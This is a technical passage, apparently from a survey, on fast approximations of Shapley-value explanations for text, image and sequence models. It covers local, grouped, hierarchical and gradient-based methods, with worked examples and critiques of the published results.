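Chen, Song and colleagues also describe a version of C-Shapley that uses regression instead of explicit block weights. It runs the model on every n-gram of up to k words, or every square of up to k × k pixels, which takes about kd runs, and then fits the additive model with Kernel SHAP's weights. Their experiments used this version, with n-grams of up to four words and squares of up to 4 × 4 pixels, so the error in the printed block weights does not affect the published masking results.

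For "not very good" with n-grams of up to two words, the fit gives −0.125 for "not", 0.25 for "very" and 2.375 for "good". Like L-Shapley, it misses the negation, because none of the five n-grams contains both "not" and "good". Requiring the scores to sum to −1, as Kernel SHAP does, changes them to −1.875, 0.25 and 0.625, which are close to the exact values. This requirement may not help with a long text, where it would spread the effect of a missed interaction over many unrelated words.

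Kernel SHAP's weights are also a poor match for n-grams. A one-word run gets d − 2 times the weight of a two-word run, or 324 times in a 326-word text. This makes sense in Kernel SHAP because there are many more pairs than single words, but a text has one fewer two-word run than it has words. With these weights, the regression would give each word nearly the score it has on its own, which Chen, Song and colleagues had warned against with their "not heartwarming" example. Flatter weights would make better use of the longer n-grams, but the paper does not mention any adjustment.

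### What the error bounds assume

Chen, Song and colleagues support ignoring distant features with two theorems. They define v(S) as the expected log-probability of the model's prediction when only the features in S are known. They prove that, averaged over inputs, L-Shapley differs from the exact score by at most 4ε and C-Shapley by at most 6ε.

The quantity ε limits how strongly feature i depends on features outside some set S within its neighbourhood. The measure of dependence is the absolute mutual information

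$$I_a(X;Z)=\mathbb{E}\left|\log\frac{P(X,Z)}{P(X)P(Z)}\right|$$

which is zero only if X and Z are independent. The dependence must stay below ε whichever other features in S are already known, and whether or not the label is known too. C-Shapley needs a similar limit on the dependence between feature i and the features that do not touch its block.

Ignoring the features outside S introduces an error of at most 2ε, with one ε for the case where the label is known and one for the case where it is not. If S is smaller than the neighbourhood, the comparison takes two steps, which doubles the bound to 4ε. C-Shapley also ignores the disconnected parts of each coalition, which adds another 2ε. With ε = 0.1, the bound for L-Shapley is 0.4 on the log scale, equivalent to multiplying a probability by about 1.5. A single explanation can have a larger error, because the bound applies to the average.

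The C-Shapley bound fails for the printed weights when k is small. If one word alone determines the prediction and is independent of all the others, ε is zero, so the error bound is zero too. But with k = 1, the printed weights give that word only 8/15 of its exact score. Counting neighbours inside N_k(i) removes this shortfall.

The condition on ε is also stricter than the Markovian structure Chen, Song and colleagues compare it to. Markovian structure usually means that distant features carry no further information once the nearby ones are known, but the theorems also require near-independence when none of the nearby features are known. Take a chain of binary features that starts at random and in which each feature copies the previous one with probability 0.9. The chain is Markovian, but features two steps apart still have a correlation of 0.64, and the correlation takes 11 steps to fall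 below 0.1. Words in real articles are related over longer distances, since a football report mentions players and goals throughout.

The experiments used a different value function from the theorems. Chen, Song and colleagues replaced missing words with padding and missing pixels with the average pixel value, so v(S) was the output with missing features set to a single baseline, not a conditional expectation. With a baseline, correlations in the data do not matter. If two distant words always appear together but the network uses only one of them, ε is large, yet L-Shapley can still be exact. A small ε also does not restrict how the network responds to padding, and its training data may never have included a lone word surrounded by padding. For the scores in the experiments, the relevant condition is that the network's interactions on padded inputs stay within the neighbourhood, which the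 theorems do not address.

Padding matters especially for local methods because they use almost empty inputs. With k = 1, L-Shapley keeps at most three words of a review, and a 4 × 4 square covers less than 2 percent of a 32 × 32 image. A local score may therefore partly reflect how a network responds to a nearly blank input, as Covert and colleagues' tests with missing patches suggest.

### Long-range links in deep networks

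Whether interactions are local depends partly on the architecture. The simplest text network in these experiments used filters three words wide, the same width as a neighbourhood with k = 1, but then kept only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the text. If two phrases at opposite ends of a review activate the same filter equally, removing one doesn't change that filter's output, but removing both does. Phrases can therefore interact at any distance, so even a network with narrow filters is only approximately local. Chen, Song and colleagues also tested an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from word to word. L-Shapley with k = 1 did poorly on it in masking tests, and they suggest this is probably because the LSTM relies on longer phrases.

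There is even less reason to expect a transformer to be local, since attention connects all its tokens in every layer. Training might still make most interactions local, because related words often stand close together, but this would need checking for each network. However, Fumagalli and colleagues found substantial interactions among more than five features in DistilBERT, and an interaction among six words cannot fit into a five-word neighbourhood. Prompts for language models also often put a document first and a question at the end, in which case L-Shapley would score the sentence containing the answer without ever showing the model the question.

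L-Shapley and C-Shapley are defined for any connected graph, so an analyst could link words by grammar instead of word order. In "not very good", both "not" and "very" modify "good". If each is linked to "good" but not to the other, L-Shapley with k = 1 and the Myerson value both give the exact Shapley values, −2, 0.5 and 0.5, because every interaction is now between linked words. With a real model, the analyst would have to guess in advance which words interact, and the model's interactions may not follow the grammar.

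### Sliding windows for language models

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, apply a similar idea to the prompts of large language models, but they keep everything outside a local window in place. The window covers w neighbouring features and slides along the prompt one position at a time. At each position, the method computes Shapley values for the features inside the window. Each feature's final score is the average of its values over all the windows that contain it. A window of one feature gives the occlusion score, and a window as long as the prompt gives the exact Shapley value.

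With w = 2, the first window in "not very good" contains "not" and "very", and "good" is always present. "Not" scores −4 and "very" +1. In the second window, where "not" is always present, "very" scores +0.5 and "good" −1.5. The final scores are −4, 0.75 and −1.5. The method detects the negation that L-Shapley missed with k = 1, but its scores add up to −4.75, far from the actual output of −1. Keeping the outside words makes the inputs more realistic, but as with occlusion, a fact that a prompt states in two distant places gets no credit in either.

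Naudot and colleagues also study the randomness of generated replies. If a direct implementation of the Shapley formula asks for a new reply each time it needs v(S), the terms that should cancel in the sum of the scores no longer do, so efficiency fails. Their cached variant stores the first value for each coalition and uses it throughout. They compare the variants on efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom, which gives a score of zero to a feature that never changes the output:

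| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Replies for n features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reply every time | no | yes | yes | about n × 2ⁿ |
| Cached replies | yes | yes | yes | 2ⁿ |
| Sliding window of w features | no | no | yes | 2ʷ × (n − w + 1) |
| Occlusion | no | yes | yes | n + 1 |

The two "yes" entries in the first row apply only when the values drawn happen to be exactly equal. When the replies vary at random, two interchangeable words will usually receive different scores.

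To prove that the sliding window breaks two axioms, Naudot and colleagues use a game with four players in a row, a to d, and windows of two. The pairs {a, b} and {b, c} are worth 1, all four players together are worth 2, and every other coalition is worth 0. Their printed calculation removes the players outside the window, but their algorithm keeps them. With those players kept, the scores are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The conclusion still holds, because the scores sum to 3.25 instead of 2, and players a and c score differently although they contribute the same to every coalition.

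Caching makes the scores consistent with one another but does not remove the noise, because the stored values still come from a single random draw. Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the model is less random than it is. They also point out that averaging several replies does not restore efficiency if each term uses a new average. Storing one average per coalition would restore efficiency and reduce the noise, but it would require several times as many replies.

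They also ran a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, in which the features were a patient's symptoms and the model suggested a diagnosis. They measured how similar each reply was to the reply to the full prompt, then compared the resulting scores with those of the uncached Shapley method. The cached scores agreed most consistently with the uncached ones, the scores from a window of three came second, and the occlusion scores agreed least. The test covers only 4 to 10 features, and a list of symptoms has no natural order. Rearranging the list would change which symptoms share a window, which could change the scores even if the model's answers stayed the same.

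### Exact scores for automata and linear recurrent networks

For some sequence models, one can compute exact Shapley values without ignoring any interactions. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, prove this for weighted automata, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and multiply a state vector by a fixed matrix for each symbol:

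$$f(x)=\alpha^{\top}A_{x_1}A_{x_2}\cdots A_{x_d}\,\beta$$

Here α is the initial state, each subscripted A is the matrix for the symbol in its subscript, and β turns the final state into a number. Weighted automata include hidden Markov models and are equivalent to a type of linear recurrent network.

The saving is easiest to see when each missing symbol takes a random value independently of the others. A missing symbol at position j then contributes an average matrix Bⱼ. Let Tⱼ(s) be the sum of the state vectors over all the ways to keep s of the first j symbols, starting from T₀(0) = αᵀ. Each new symbol is either kept or missing, so

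$$T_j(s)=T_{j-1}(s-1)\,A_{x_j}+T_{j-1}(s)\,B_j$$

After the last symbol, multiplying T_d(s) by β gives the sum of v over all coalitions of size s. Shapley weights depend only on coalition size, so these totals are enough to compute the values. Scoring one symbol takes two passes, one with the symbol always kept and one with it always missing, and a weighted sum of the differences between their totals. For 20 symbols, each pass computes 231 vectors, whereas enumeration would cover more than a million coalitions.

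Marzouk and de la Higuera go further by allowing the symbols to depend on each other. They use the conditional value function and assume that the data follow a Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Given the kept symbols, a missing stretch depends only on the nearest kept symbol on each side. An algorithm can therefore still work along the sequence, in time polynomial in the length of the sequence, the number of states and the number of possible symbols.

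Unlike L-Shapley's error bound, this result does not require the dependence to fade with distance. However, a Markov chain is a crude model of language, and for a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens it has 900 million transition probabilities. Tractability also depends on both the kind of model and the kind of dependence. Marzouk and de la Higuera extend the result to decision trees, but they note that the same computation is intractable for trees under a naive Bayes distribution, in which one hidden variable influences every feature.

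*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* extends exact computation to tensor networks, which store a very large table of outputs as many small, linked arrays. When the arrays form a chain, called a tensor train, the calculation resembles the matrix product above and runs well in parallel. Multiplying 1,024 matrices one after another takes 1,023 steps, but multiplying neighbouring pairs at the same time takes 10 rounds. With enough processors, the time to compute exact scores therefore grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. The paper proves this for tensor trains, linear recurrent networks, decision trees and tree ensembles. It uses the marginal value function, and the replacement values can come from a tensor train, so they need not be independent.

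The same paper identifies width as the main obstacle for binarized (two-valued) networks, for which it proved exact computation intractable even with one hidden layer. If the number of neurons per layer is fixed, the computation takes polynomial time. One way to see this is to read the inputs from left to right and count, for each first-layer neuron, how many inputs match its weights. With n inputs and w neurons, there are at most (n + 1)ʷ combinations of counts, which is polynomial in n for a fixed w. This bound is still about 10²³ for 200 inputs and ten neurons.

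A limit on the neurons' thresholds helps much more. If every neuron switches on after at most three matches, no count needs to go above three, and the counts for ten neurons have about a million combinations, however long the input is. These networks are very different from the transformers people usually want to explain. The recurrence for automata fails on a transformer because attention makes the effect of each token depend on the other tokens present, so no fixed matrix can represent that effect.

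## Shortcuts from grouping: segments, phrases and hierarchies

L-Shapley and C-Shapley save model runs by skipping coalitions of distant features. Another approach is to reduce the number of players by keeping or removing whole groups of features together. An image of 224 by 224 pixels can then have 16 players instead of 50,176. In a text, the groups might be phrases. In an image, they are often superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.

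The choice of groups affects the scores. Suppose three features add 6 to the output, but only when all three are present. Each has a Shapley value of 2. If the analyst merges features 2 and 3 into one player, that player and feature 1 split the 6 equally, because neither contributes without the other. Feature 1's score rises from 2 to 3 although the model is the same. This can't happen when interactions involve at most two features, because a group's score then equals the sum of its members' Shapley values.

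A group score also hides differences within the group. In "not very good", the group "not very" scores −1.5. A heat map that spreads this evenly gives "very" a score of −0.75 instead of +0.5. Superpixels have the same problem when they mix an object with its background. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) points out that LIME fixes its segments in advance, so it cannot correct a poor segmentation later.

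### The Owen value

In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a value for games whose players already belong to groups. It divides the credit among the groups first, then among the members of each group. Equivalently, it averages each player's marginal contribution over only the orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively.

Let feature i belong to group G, which has t members, and let there be m groups in total. Write H for a set of other groups and Q_H for all the features in them. The Owen value is

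$$\Omega_i=\sum_{H}\;\sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|H|!\,(m-|H|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(t-|S|-1)!}{t!}\,\bigl[v(Q_H\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_H\cup S)\bigr]$$

The two fractions are ordinary Shapley weights, one for the groups and one for the members of G. A coalition can include only some members of G, but it must include all or none of the members of any other group.

With groups {1} and {2, 3}, four of the six orders remain: 1-2-3, 1-3-2, 2-3-1 and 3-2-1. The interaction worth 6 goes to whichever feature is added last. Feature 1 is last in two of the orders, and features 2 and 3 are each last in one, so the scores are 3, 1.5 and 1.5 instead of 2 each.

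Grouping does not change how an interaction between two features is divided. The reverse of any allowed order also keeps the groups together, so each feature comes after the other in half of the orders and receives half of the interaction. The Owen value therefore equals the Shapley value whenever no interaction involves more than two features. In "not very good", it gives the three words −2, 0.5 and 0.5, whether the groups are "not" and "very good" or "not very" and "good".

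### The Partition explainer

The SHAP library's Partition explainer applies this idea to a hierarchy of groups. For an image, it can cut the picture in half along its longer side and keep halving the pieces down to single pixels. For a text, the library builds a tree by joining neighbouring tokens into longer and longer stretches. SHAP's documentation calls the resulting scores Owen values, but a contributor on GitHub argues that "Winter value" is the right name when groups are nested inside groups.

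Rashid and colleagues write the calculation as a recursion. Let T be a block that splits into T₁ and T₂, let feature i be in T₁, and let Q be the features outside T that are currently present:

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,T_1)$$

Half of the weight goes to the case where the other half of the block is missing, and half to the case where it is present. The algorithm works as follows:

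1. Run the model on the empty and the full input, and start with the whole input as one block.
2. Choose a block T and its context Q. Run the model on Q with T₁ added, and on Q with T₂ added.
3. Use these outputs to find the marginal contribution of each half, with and without the other half. Each of the four results becomes a new block with its own context and half the previous weight.
4. Repeat until only single features remain or the budget runs out. Divide the contribution of any unsplit block equally among its features.

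Each split takes two runs and creates four smaller problems, so a balanced tree with L levels of splits takes (2/3)(4ᴸ − 1) runs, besides the first two. (The closed formula printed by Rashid and colleagues is one level short of their own recurrence.) Since such a tree has 2ᴸ features, the cost grows with the square of the number of features:

| Features | All coalitions | Runs for a balanced tree |
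|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 172 |
| 196 | about 10⁵⁹ | about 28,000 |
| 50,176 | about 10¹⁵¹⁰⁴ | about 2 billion |

The saving depends on how balanced the hierarchy is. If every split removes just one feature, the algorithm evaluates all 2ᵈ coalitions and still does not return Shapley values, because it weights the coalitions differently.

Even a balanced tree is too expensive at the level of pixels. With 1,000 runs, the algorithm could divide an image evenly into only 32 blocks, since 64 blocks would take more than 2,700. Rashid and colleagues therefore describe an adaptive version, which next splits the block with the largest total score. This gives fine detail around an important object and leaves much of the background in large blocks. (The pseudo-code in their appendix orders blocks by weight alone, which would work down the tree evenly.)

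A binary tree also never divides a three-way interaction equally, because some split must separate one of the three features from the other two, and that feature receives half the credit. The library's newer CoalitionExplainer, described in SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*, avoids this by allowing more than two groups at each level. A level with K groups has up to 2ᴷ combinations to run.

### Cutting through a phrase or an object

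The three-word example has no three-way interaction, so it cannot show what a badly placed boundary does. Suppose another classifier treats "not very good" as a harsher verdict and gives it −2.5 instead of −1, with all the other outputs unchanged. The three words now share an extra interaction of −1.5:

| Method | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Owen value, "not" and "very good" | −2.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
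| Owen value, "not very" and "good" | −2.375 | 0.125 | −0.25 |

Moving the boundary by one word changes the sign of the score for "good". All three rows add up to −2.5, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem.

Suppose a network recognises a dog in an image only when all four patches of the head are visible, and together they add 12 to the output. The Shapley value gives each patch 3. If a boundary separates one patch from the other three, the Owen value gives that patch 6 and the others 2 each. The isolated patch looks three times as important as each of the others because of where the boundary lies.

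Fixed segments give a different result again. Suppose the isolated head patch shares a segment with nine patches of grass. The segment scores 6, and spreading this evenly gives each of its ten patches 0.6, so the heat map understates the head patch and gives credit to the grass. Splitting the segment further would return the credit to the head patch, but the segment's total would still be 6.

### Searching quadrants with h-Shap

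Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, reduce the computation further by ignoring regions that seem irrelevant. Their method, h-Shap, cuts an image into four quadrants and runs the model on all 16 combinations of masked and unmasked quadrants. It computes the exact Shapley value of each quadrant and drops any whose value does not exceed a threshold, such as zero. It then cuts each remaining quadrant into four and repeats the process with the rest of the image masked. The search stops at a chosen minimum size, and the remaining regions receive equal credit.

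If k of the smallest regions are relevant, the search takes at most 16k runs per level. Four levels of splitting divide a 224 by 224 image into 256 regions of 14 by 14 pixels. Finding a single relevant region among them takes at most 64 runs.

The scores are exact if the model behaves like a logical OR, outputting 1 when at least one relevant feature is visible and 0 otherwise. The search must also use a threshold of zero and continue down to single features. Each of the k relevant features then has a Shapley value of 1/k, so finding them determines all the scores. Detecting malaria in a blood smear roughly fits the OR condition, because one infected cell makes the whole sample positive.

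The OR assumption fails if a boundary cuts through an object that the model recognises only as a whole. Suppose half the object lies in the upper-left quadrant and half in the upper-right. At the first level, each of these quadrants scores 1/2, so h-Shap searches both. But it masks one while searching inside the other, so the model's input never contains the complete object. Every smaller region scores zero, and h-Shap finds nothing. The Partition explainer would still find both halves because it also tests each one with the other present.

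Teneggi and colleagues suggest shifting the grid and averaging the results. They also found that the maps failed on the blood smears when the smallest regions were 5 by 5 pixels, too small for the network to recognise part of a cell. A quadrant containing evidence both for and against a class could also score zero overall, and h-Shap would then discard both.

The experiments used three tasks that suit the assumption: finding crosses among coloured shapes, malaria parasites in blood smears, and green lights in street scenes. h-Shap was 10 to 100 times faster than other Shapley-based methods and matched the known locations of the objects more closely. Only Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map from a network's internal activations and gradients, was faster, but its maps were less accurate. These results are good evidence for using h-Shap to find small, separate objects, but the experiments didn't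 test it on scenes that a network recognises from several parts together.

### Trees that follow the image

ShapBPT keeps the Partition explainer's recursion but replaces its rectangles with regions that follow the colours of the image. It starts with every pixel as a separate region, then repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

$$\text{squared colour range}\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

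measured on the merged region. The colour term delays merges across strong edges, and the area term keeps the tree fairly balanced. After the last merge, the algorithm works back down the tree and splits the regions with the most credit. A dark dog on pale grass might separate from its background after a few splits, whereas rectangles would need many small blocks to follow its outline.

The simplest test used an artificial model whose output was the fraction of an object's pixels that were visible. This model has no interactions between pixels, so the Owen and Shapley values are the same, and the only errors come from blocks that contain both object and background. On 574 images, ShapBPT scored better than the rectangular tree at every budget in the main comparison (100, 500 and 1,000 runs). The rectangular tree needed a much larger budget to reach similar results.

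Rashid and colleagues also tested real networks, including two vision transformers, and ShapBPT usually did better than rectangles. But several of their measures compare the explanation with the outline of the object, which favours a tree built from colour edges even if the network relies on only part of the object, or on the background. Measures based on the network's output are less affected by this problem, but they gave more mixed results for one network, a ResNet-50 classifier. Rectangles did slightly better there when restoring the highest-scoring pixels first, while ShapBPT did better when removing them.

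In a user study, 20 students ranked four kinds of heat map on four images. They put ShapBPT first in 51 percent of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33 percent and the rectangular tree in 6 percent. The difference between ShapBPT and Grad-CAM was not significant at the 5 percent level. The students said they liked ShapBPT's crisp, clean maps, but this preference doesn't measure how faithful the maps were to the network.

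### Shapes as players

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, September 2026) proposed using shapes as the players. It finds connected regions that are lighter or darker than each of a series of brightness levels and fills any holes in them. It discards shapes that overlap too much with ones already chosen, then labels the rest by size and form, such as "small circle" or "large rectangle". Kernel SHAP estimates the shapes' scores, with grey replacing missing shapes. Since the labels mean the same thing in every image, an analyst can also count which kinds of shape support a class across a dataset.

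Some shapes lie inside others, which complicates the scores because a pixel stays visible if any shape containing it is present. Suppose a network relies only on a small circle inside a large rectangle. Keeping either shape reveals the circle, so the two share the credit equally, although the rest of the rectangle is irrelevant.

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested three networks on five datasets using insertion and deletion tests, which restore or remove the highest-scoring parts first and track the output. High insertion scores and low deletion scores are better. The table compares MorphoSHAP with the best score among the other methods:

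| Dataset | Insertion, MorphoSHAP | Insertion, best other | Deletion, MorphoSHAP | Deletion, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.876 | 0.847 | 0.126 | 0.144 |
| Galaxy10 (galaxies) | 0.876 | 0.843 | 0.116 | 0.074 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.885 | 0.683 | 0.116 | 0.197 |
| Waterbirds (birds) | 0.889 | 0.907 | 0.257 | 0.280 |
| TissueMNIST (tissue) | 0.820 | 0.552 | 0.144 | 0.139 |

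MorphoSHAP scores best on four datasets for insertion and three for deletion, but Prabhakaran and colleagues don't test every method with the same units. They add or remove whole shapes for MorphoSHAP, and use each competing method's own units for that method. This difference can change the scores even when two explanations identify the same object.

For example, suppose an object fills 40 percent of an image and the output is the fraction of the object that is visible. Restoring the image pixel by pixel, in the best order, gives an insertion score of 0.8, because the output reaches its maximum only after 40 percent of the pixels are restored. If the image is instead restored one shape at a time, and the object is one of ten shapes, the output reaches its maximum after the first step and the score is 0.95. The large lead on EuroSAT could therefore come partly from the units. A fairer test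 would convert every explanation to a ranking of pixels and restore the same number of pixels at each step.

The Waterbirds results also contain an inconsistency. For integrated gradients, a method based on the slopes of the network's output, the combined deletion score is 0.312, but the scores for the three separate networks (0.260, 0.143 and 0.269) average 0.224. If the separate figures are right, integrated gradients did better than MorphoSHAP on this test.

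MorphoSHAP took 0.13 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 0.29 for ShapBPT, 0.82 for Kernel SHAP on superpixels and 0.02 for Grad-CAM. MorphoSHAP was faster than Kernel SHAP even though both had a budget of 1,024 coalitions. A likely reason is that many images contain only a few shapes. Eight shapes form only 256 coalitions, and in a separate test MorphoSHAP's results stopped improving at about 256 samples.

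In one study, 43 participants chose MorphoSHAP's map as the clearest in about 60 percent of trials. When shown only the highlighted part of an image, they identified the object correctly 89.7 percent of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7 percent with Grad-CAM. Prabhakaran and colleagues expect their method to work less well when a network relies on texture, which has no clear shape.

### Phrases, parse trees and old events

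For text, a hierarchy can come from the model's behaviour. HEDGE, which Hanjie Chen, Guangtao Zheng and Yangfeng Ji introduced in 2020, starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts it where the interaction between the two sides is weakest. In "not very good", the interaction between "not" and "very good" is −1 − 0 − 3 = −4, and the interaction between "not very" and "good" is −1 − 0 − 2 = −3. The second is smaller in magnitude, so the first cut would separate "good" from "not very", although a grammarian would probably keep "very good" together.

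HEDGE then scores each phrase by the model's output for that phrase alone. These scores are not Shapley values. Because "not" alone scores zero, a reader can see the negation only in the longer phrases. Chen, Zheng and Ji reported that, on film-review classifiers including BERT, removing HEDGE's top-scoring words generally reduced the model's confidence more than removing those chosen by competing methods.

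SyntaxShap, developed by Kenza Amara, Rita Sevastjanova and Mennatallah El-Assady in 2024, takes its structure from grammar instead. It explains a language model's next-word prediction using only the coalitions that fit the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it modifies. Its developers reported that its explanations were more faithful and coherent than those of existing methods. As with grammatical links in L-Shapley, the interactions between words in the model may not follow the tree.

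João Bento, Pedro Saleiro and colleagues published TimeSHAP in 2021 to explain recurrent networks that read long series of events. It divides the series into recent and older events and computes a Shapley value for each group. It moves the boundary further back until the older group's value is close to zero. It then treats the older events as one player and uses Kernel SHAP to score each recent event.

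Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a bank's model for detecting stolen accounts. For the cases that the model flagged, they could keep only about the latest 10 percent of each series, because the older events had little effect on the score. Merging old events is sensible when they barely affect the model's output. But a group score near zero can also mean that large effects cancel out, for instance if an old password change raises the fraud score and years of ordinary payments lower it. Checking for this by splitting the older group once more, at a few different points, would take little computation.

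## Shortcuts inside the network: Deep SHAP, gradients and trained explainers

Even with grouped features, explaining each new input takes hundreds or thousands of model runs. Backward methods such as Deep SHAP need far fewer because they use the network's layers to divide credit among the features. Trained explainers do most of the computation in advance, by training a second network to produce the scores. Both explain new inputs quickly, but their errors are hard to notice.

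### Passing credit back through the layers

A deep network is a chain of simple operations, and Lundberg and Lee noticed that the Shapley values of many of these operations are easy to compute. In a weighted sum, each input's score is its weight times its change from the baseline. An activation function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, has a single input, so that input's score is the whole change in the output. A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its M inputs, and their scores take about M² steps to compute if the inputs are sorted first.

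Deep SHAP combines these small results into scores for the whole network:

1. Run the network on the input and on the baseline, and record the value of every neuron in both runs.
2. For each operation, compute the Shapley values of its immediate inputs.
3. Divide each of these values by the change in that input from its baseline. The result is a multiplier, the credit per unit of change.
4. Work back from the output to each feature, multiplying the multipliers along every path and adding up the paths.
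5. Multiply each feature's total by the feature's own change from the baseline.

For a feature i that affects the output f through neurons j, this gives

$$\phi_i\approx(x_i-x'_i)\sum_j m_{i\to j}\,m_{j\to f}$$

where each m is a multiplier. The formula copies the chain rule of calculus, and Lundberg and Lee adapted it from DeepLIFT, replacing that method's heuristic rules with Shapley values. It is only an approximation. As Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, point out, the chain rule does not hold in general for Shapley values.

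A single neuron is enough to show the problem. Let f = max(0, 2a − b), with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of zero:

| Features kept | 2a − b | f |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 2 |
| b | −1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Feature a adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes after b, so its Shapley value is 1.5. Feature b adds nothing if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes after a, so its Shapley value is −0.5. The sum 2a − b and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so Deep SHAP gives the ReLU a multiplier of 1. The weights are 2 and −1, so Deep SHAP scores a at 2 and b at −1.

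The exact calculation uses the ReLU's output at four values of the sum: 0, 2, −1 and 1. Deep SHAP uses only 0 and 1, and between those two points the ReLU is a straight line. Its scores therefore don't reflect that b has no effect when a is absent. Deep SHAP preserves the total at every layer even when it divides that total badly, so both sets of scores sum to 1 and the usual check on the scores' total can't reveal the error.

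The result also depends on how the network is built. The same function can be written as max(2a, b) − b, with a max unit that receives 2a and b separately. The Shapley values within that unit are 1.5 for 2a and 0.5 for b. Subtracting b lowers b's score by 1, so Deep SHAP now gives 1.5 and −0.5, which are the exact Shapley values. Deep SHAP can therefore give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function, which never happens with exact Shapley values.

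DeepLIFT's simpler rule, which gives 2 and −1 for max(0, 2a − b), is called Rescale. DeepLIFT also has a more careful rule, RevealCancel, for a weighted sum followed by an activation function. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) describes how RevealCancel relates to Shapley values. The rule treats the positive contributions to the sum as one player and the negative contributions as another, and computes exact Shapley values for these two players. In max(0, 2a − b), each player is a single feature, so RevealCancel gives the features' exact Shapley values, 1.5 and −0.5. With more features it is approximate, because it divides each player's credit among its features in proportion to their contributions.

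### Many baselines and chains of models

Lundberg and Lee used the average input as the baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, showed that this is wrong for the marginal value function unless the model is linear. The marginal value function is an average of single-baseline value functions, so its Shapley values are the average of the single-baseline scores over a set D of baseline inputs:

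$$\phi_i(x)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x'\in D}\phi_i(x,x')$$

One experiment compared a single baseline with many on a convolutional network that classified small colour photographs. With an all-black baseline, dark pixels received little credit even where they seemed to matter. Averaging over 1,000 random training images as baselines gave those pixels much more credit. The average would be correct if the scores for each baseline were exact, but Deep SHAP's scores contain errors that may not cancel when averaged.

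The baselines also determine which comparison the scores describe. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained a network's mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man. Compared with the general population, his age and sex accounted for much of the prediction. Compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered more. They suggest choosing baselines by clustering people on characteristics they can't change.

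The same paper extends Deep SHAP to chains of separate models. For example, a bank's model may use a credit score that another company's model produces. Suppose an applicant's credit score is 50 points above its baseline and the bank's explanation gives it +0.8. Each point is then worth 0.016, and a fact about the applicant that accounts for 20 of the points receives 0.32. Chen, Lundberg and Lee prove that the scores at every stage sum to the final output minus its baseline value. The two companies can produce an explanation together without sharing their models, as long as they use the same baselines.

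The division fails when an intermediate value equals its baseline, and the formula sets the result to zero. Features that cancel each other out can therefore receive scores of zero even when their exact scores are not zero. For f = max(0, a − b) with both features equal to 1 and a zero baseline, the exact scores are 0.5 and −0.5, but the formula gives zero to both.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested Deep SHAP by timing it and by hiding high-scoring features. One test used a chain of models in which an image network passed its output to boosted trees that recognised handwritten zeros. Deep SHAP did about as well as Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method and better than Kernel SHAP and LIME, in roughly a tenth of the time or less. These results show that the scores can be useful, but not how close they are to Shapley values, because the tests did not measure error against exact values. Chen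 and colleagues recommend the method for debugging and for finding scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running an exact or convergent method to completion, or using a model that people can interpret directly.

### Integrated and expected gradients

Gradients describe the effect of very small changes, whereas a removed feature may change a great deal. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, average the slopes along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

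$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the line.

For max(0, 2a − b), every point on the line has a = b = t, so 2a − b equals t and is positive all the way. The slopes are therefore always 2 and −1, and integrated gradients also give scores of 2 and −1. These scores are exact for integrated gradients, but they are not the Shapley values.

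If we cut each feature into 1,000 thin slices and add all 2,000 slices in random order, about the same share of each feature is present at every step, so a and b rise together. The sum stays positive almost throughout, each slice of a adds about 0.002, and each slice of b subtracts about 0.001. In the limit of infinitely thin slices, a receives 2 and b receives −1. This limit is the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to games in which each player has a negligible effect. Ancona and colleagues say it is unclear how well this applies to inputs with few features, each of which may have a large effect.

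Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ even without a ReLU. For f = ab², with both features equal to 1 and a zero baseline, the output is 1 only when both features are present, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Integrated gradients give 1/3 to a and 2/3 to b, because b's slope is 2ab and a's is b². The extra credit for b may make sense if b can take any value between 0 and 1, but it is harder to justify when b represents a word that is either present or removed.

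For text, the line connects embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. A point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and a padding symbol usually doesn't correspond to any word, so the slopes there may have little to do with how the network handles real text.

Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced in 2019, use many baselines instead of one:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i=\mathbb{E}_{x',\,t}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

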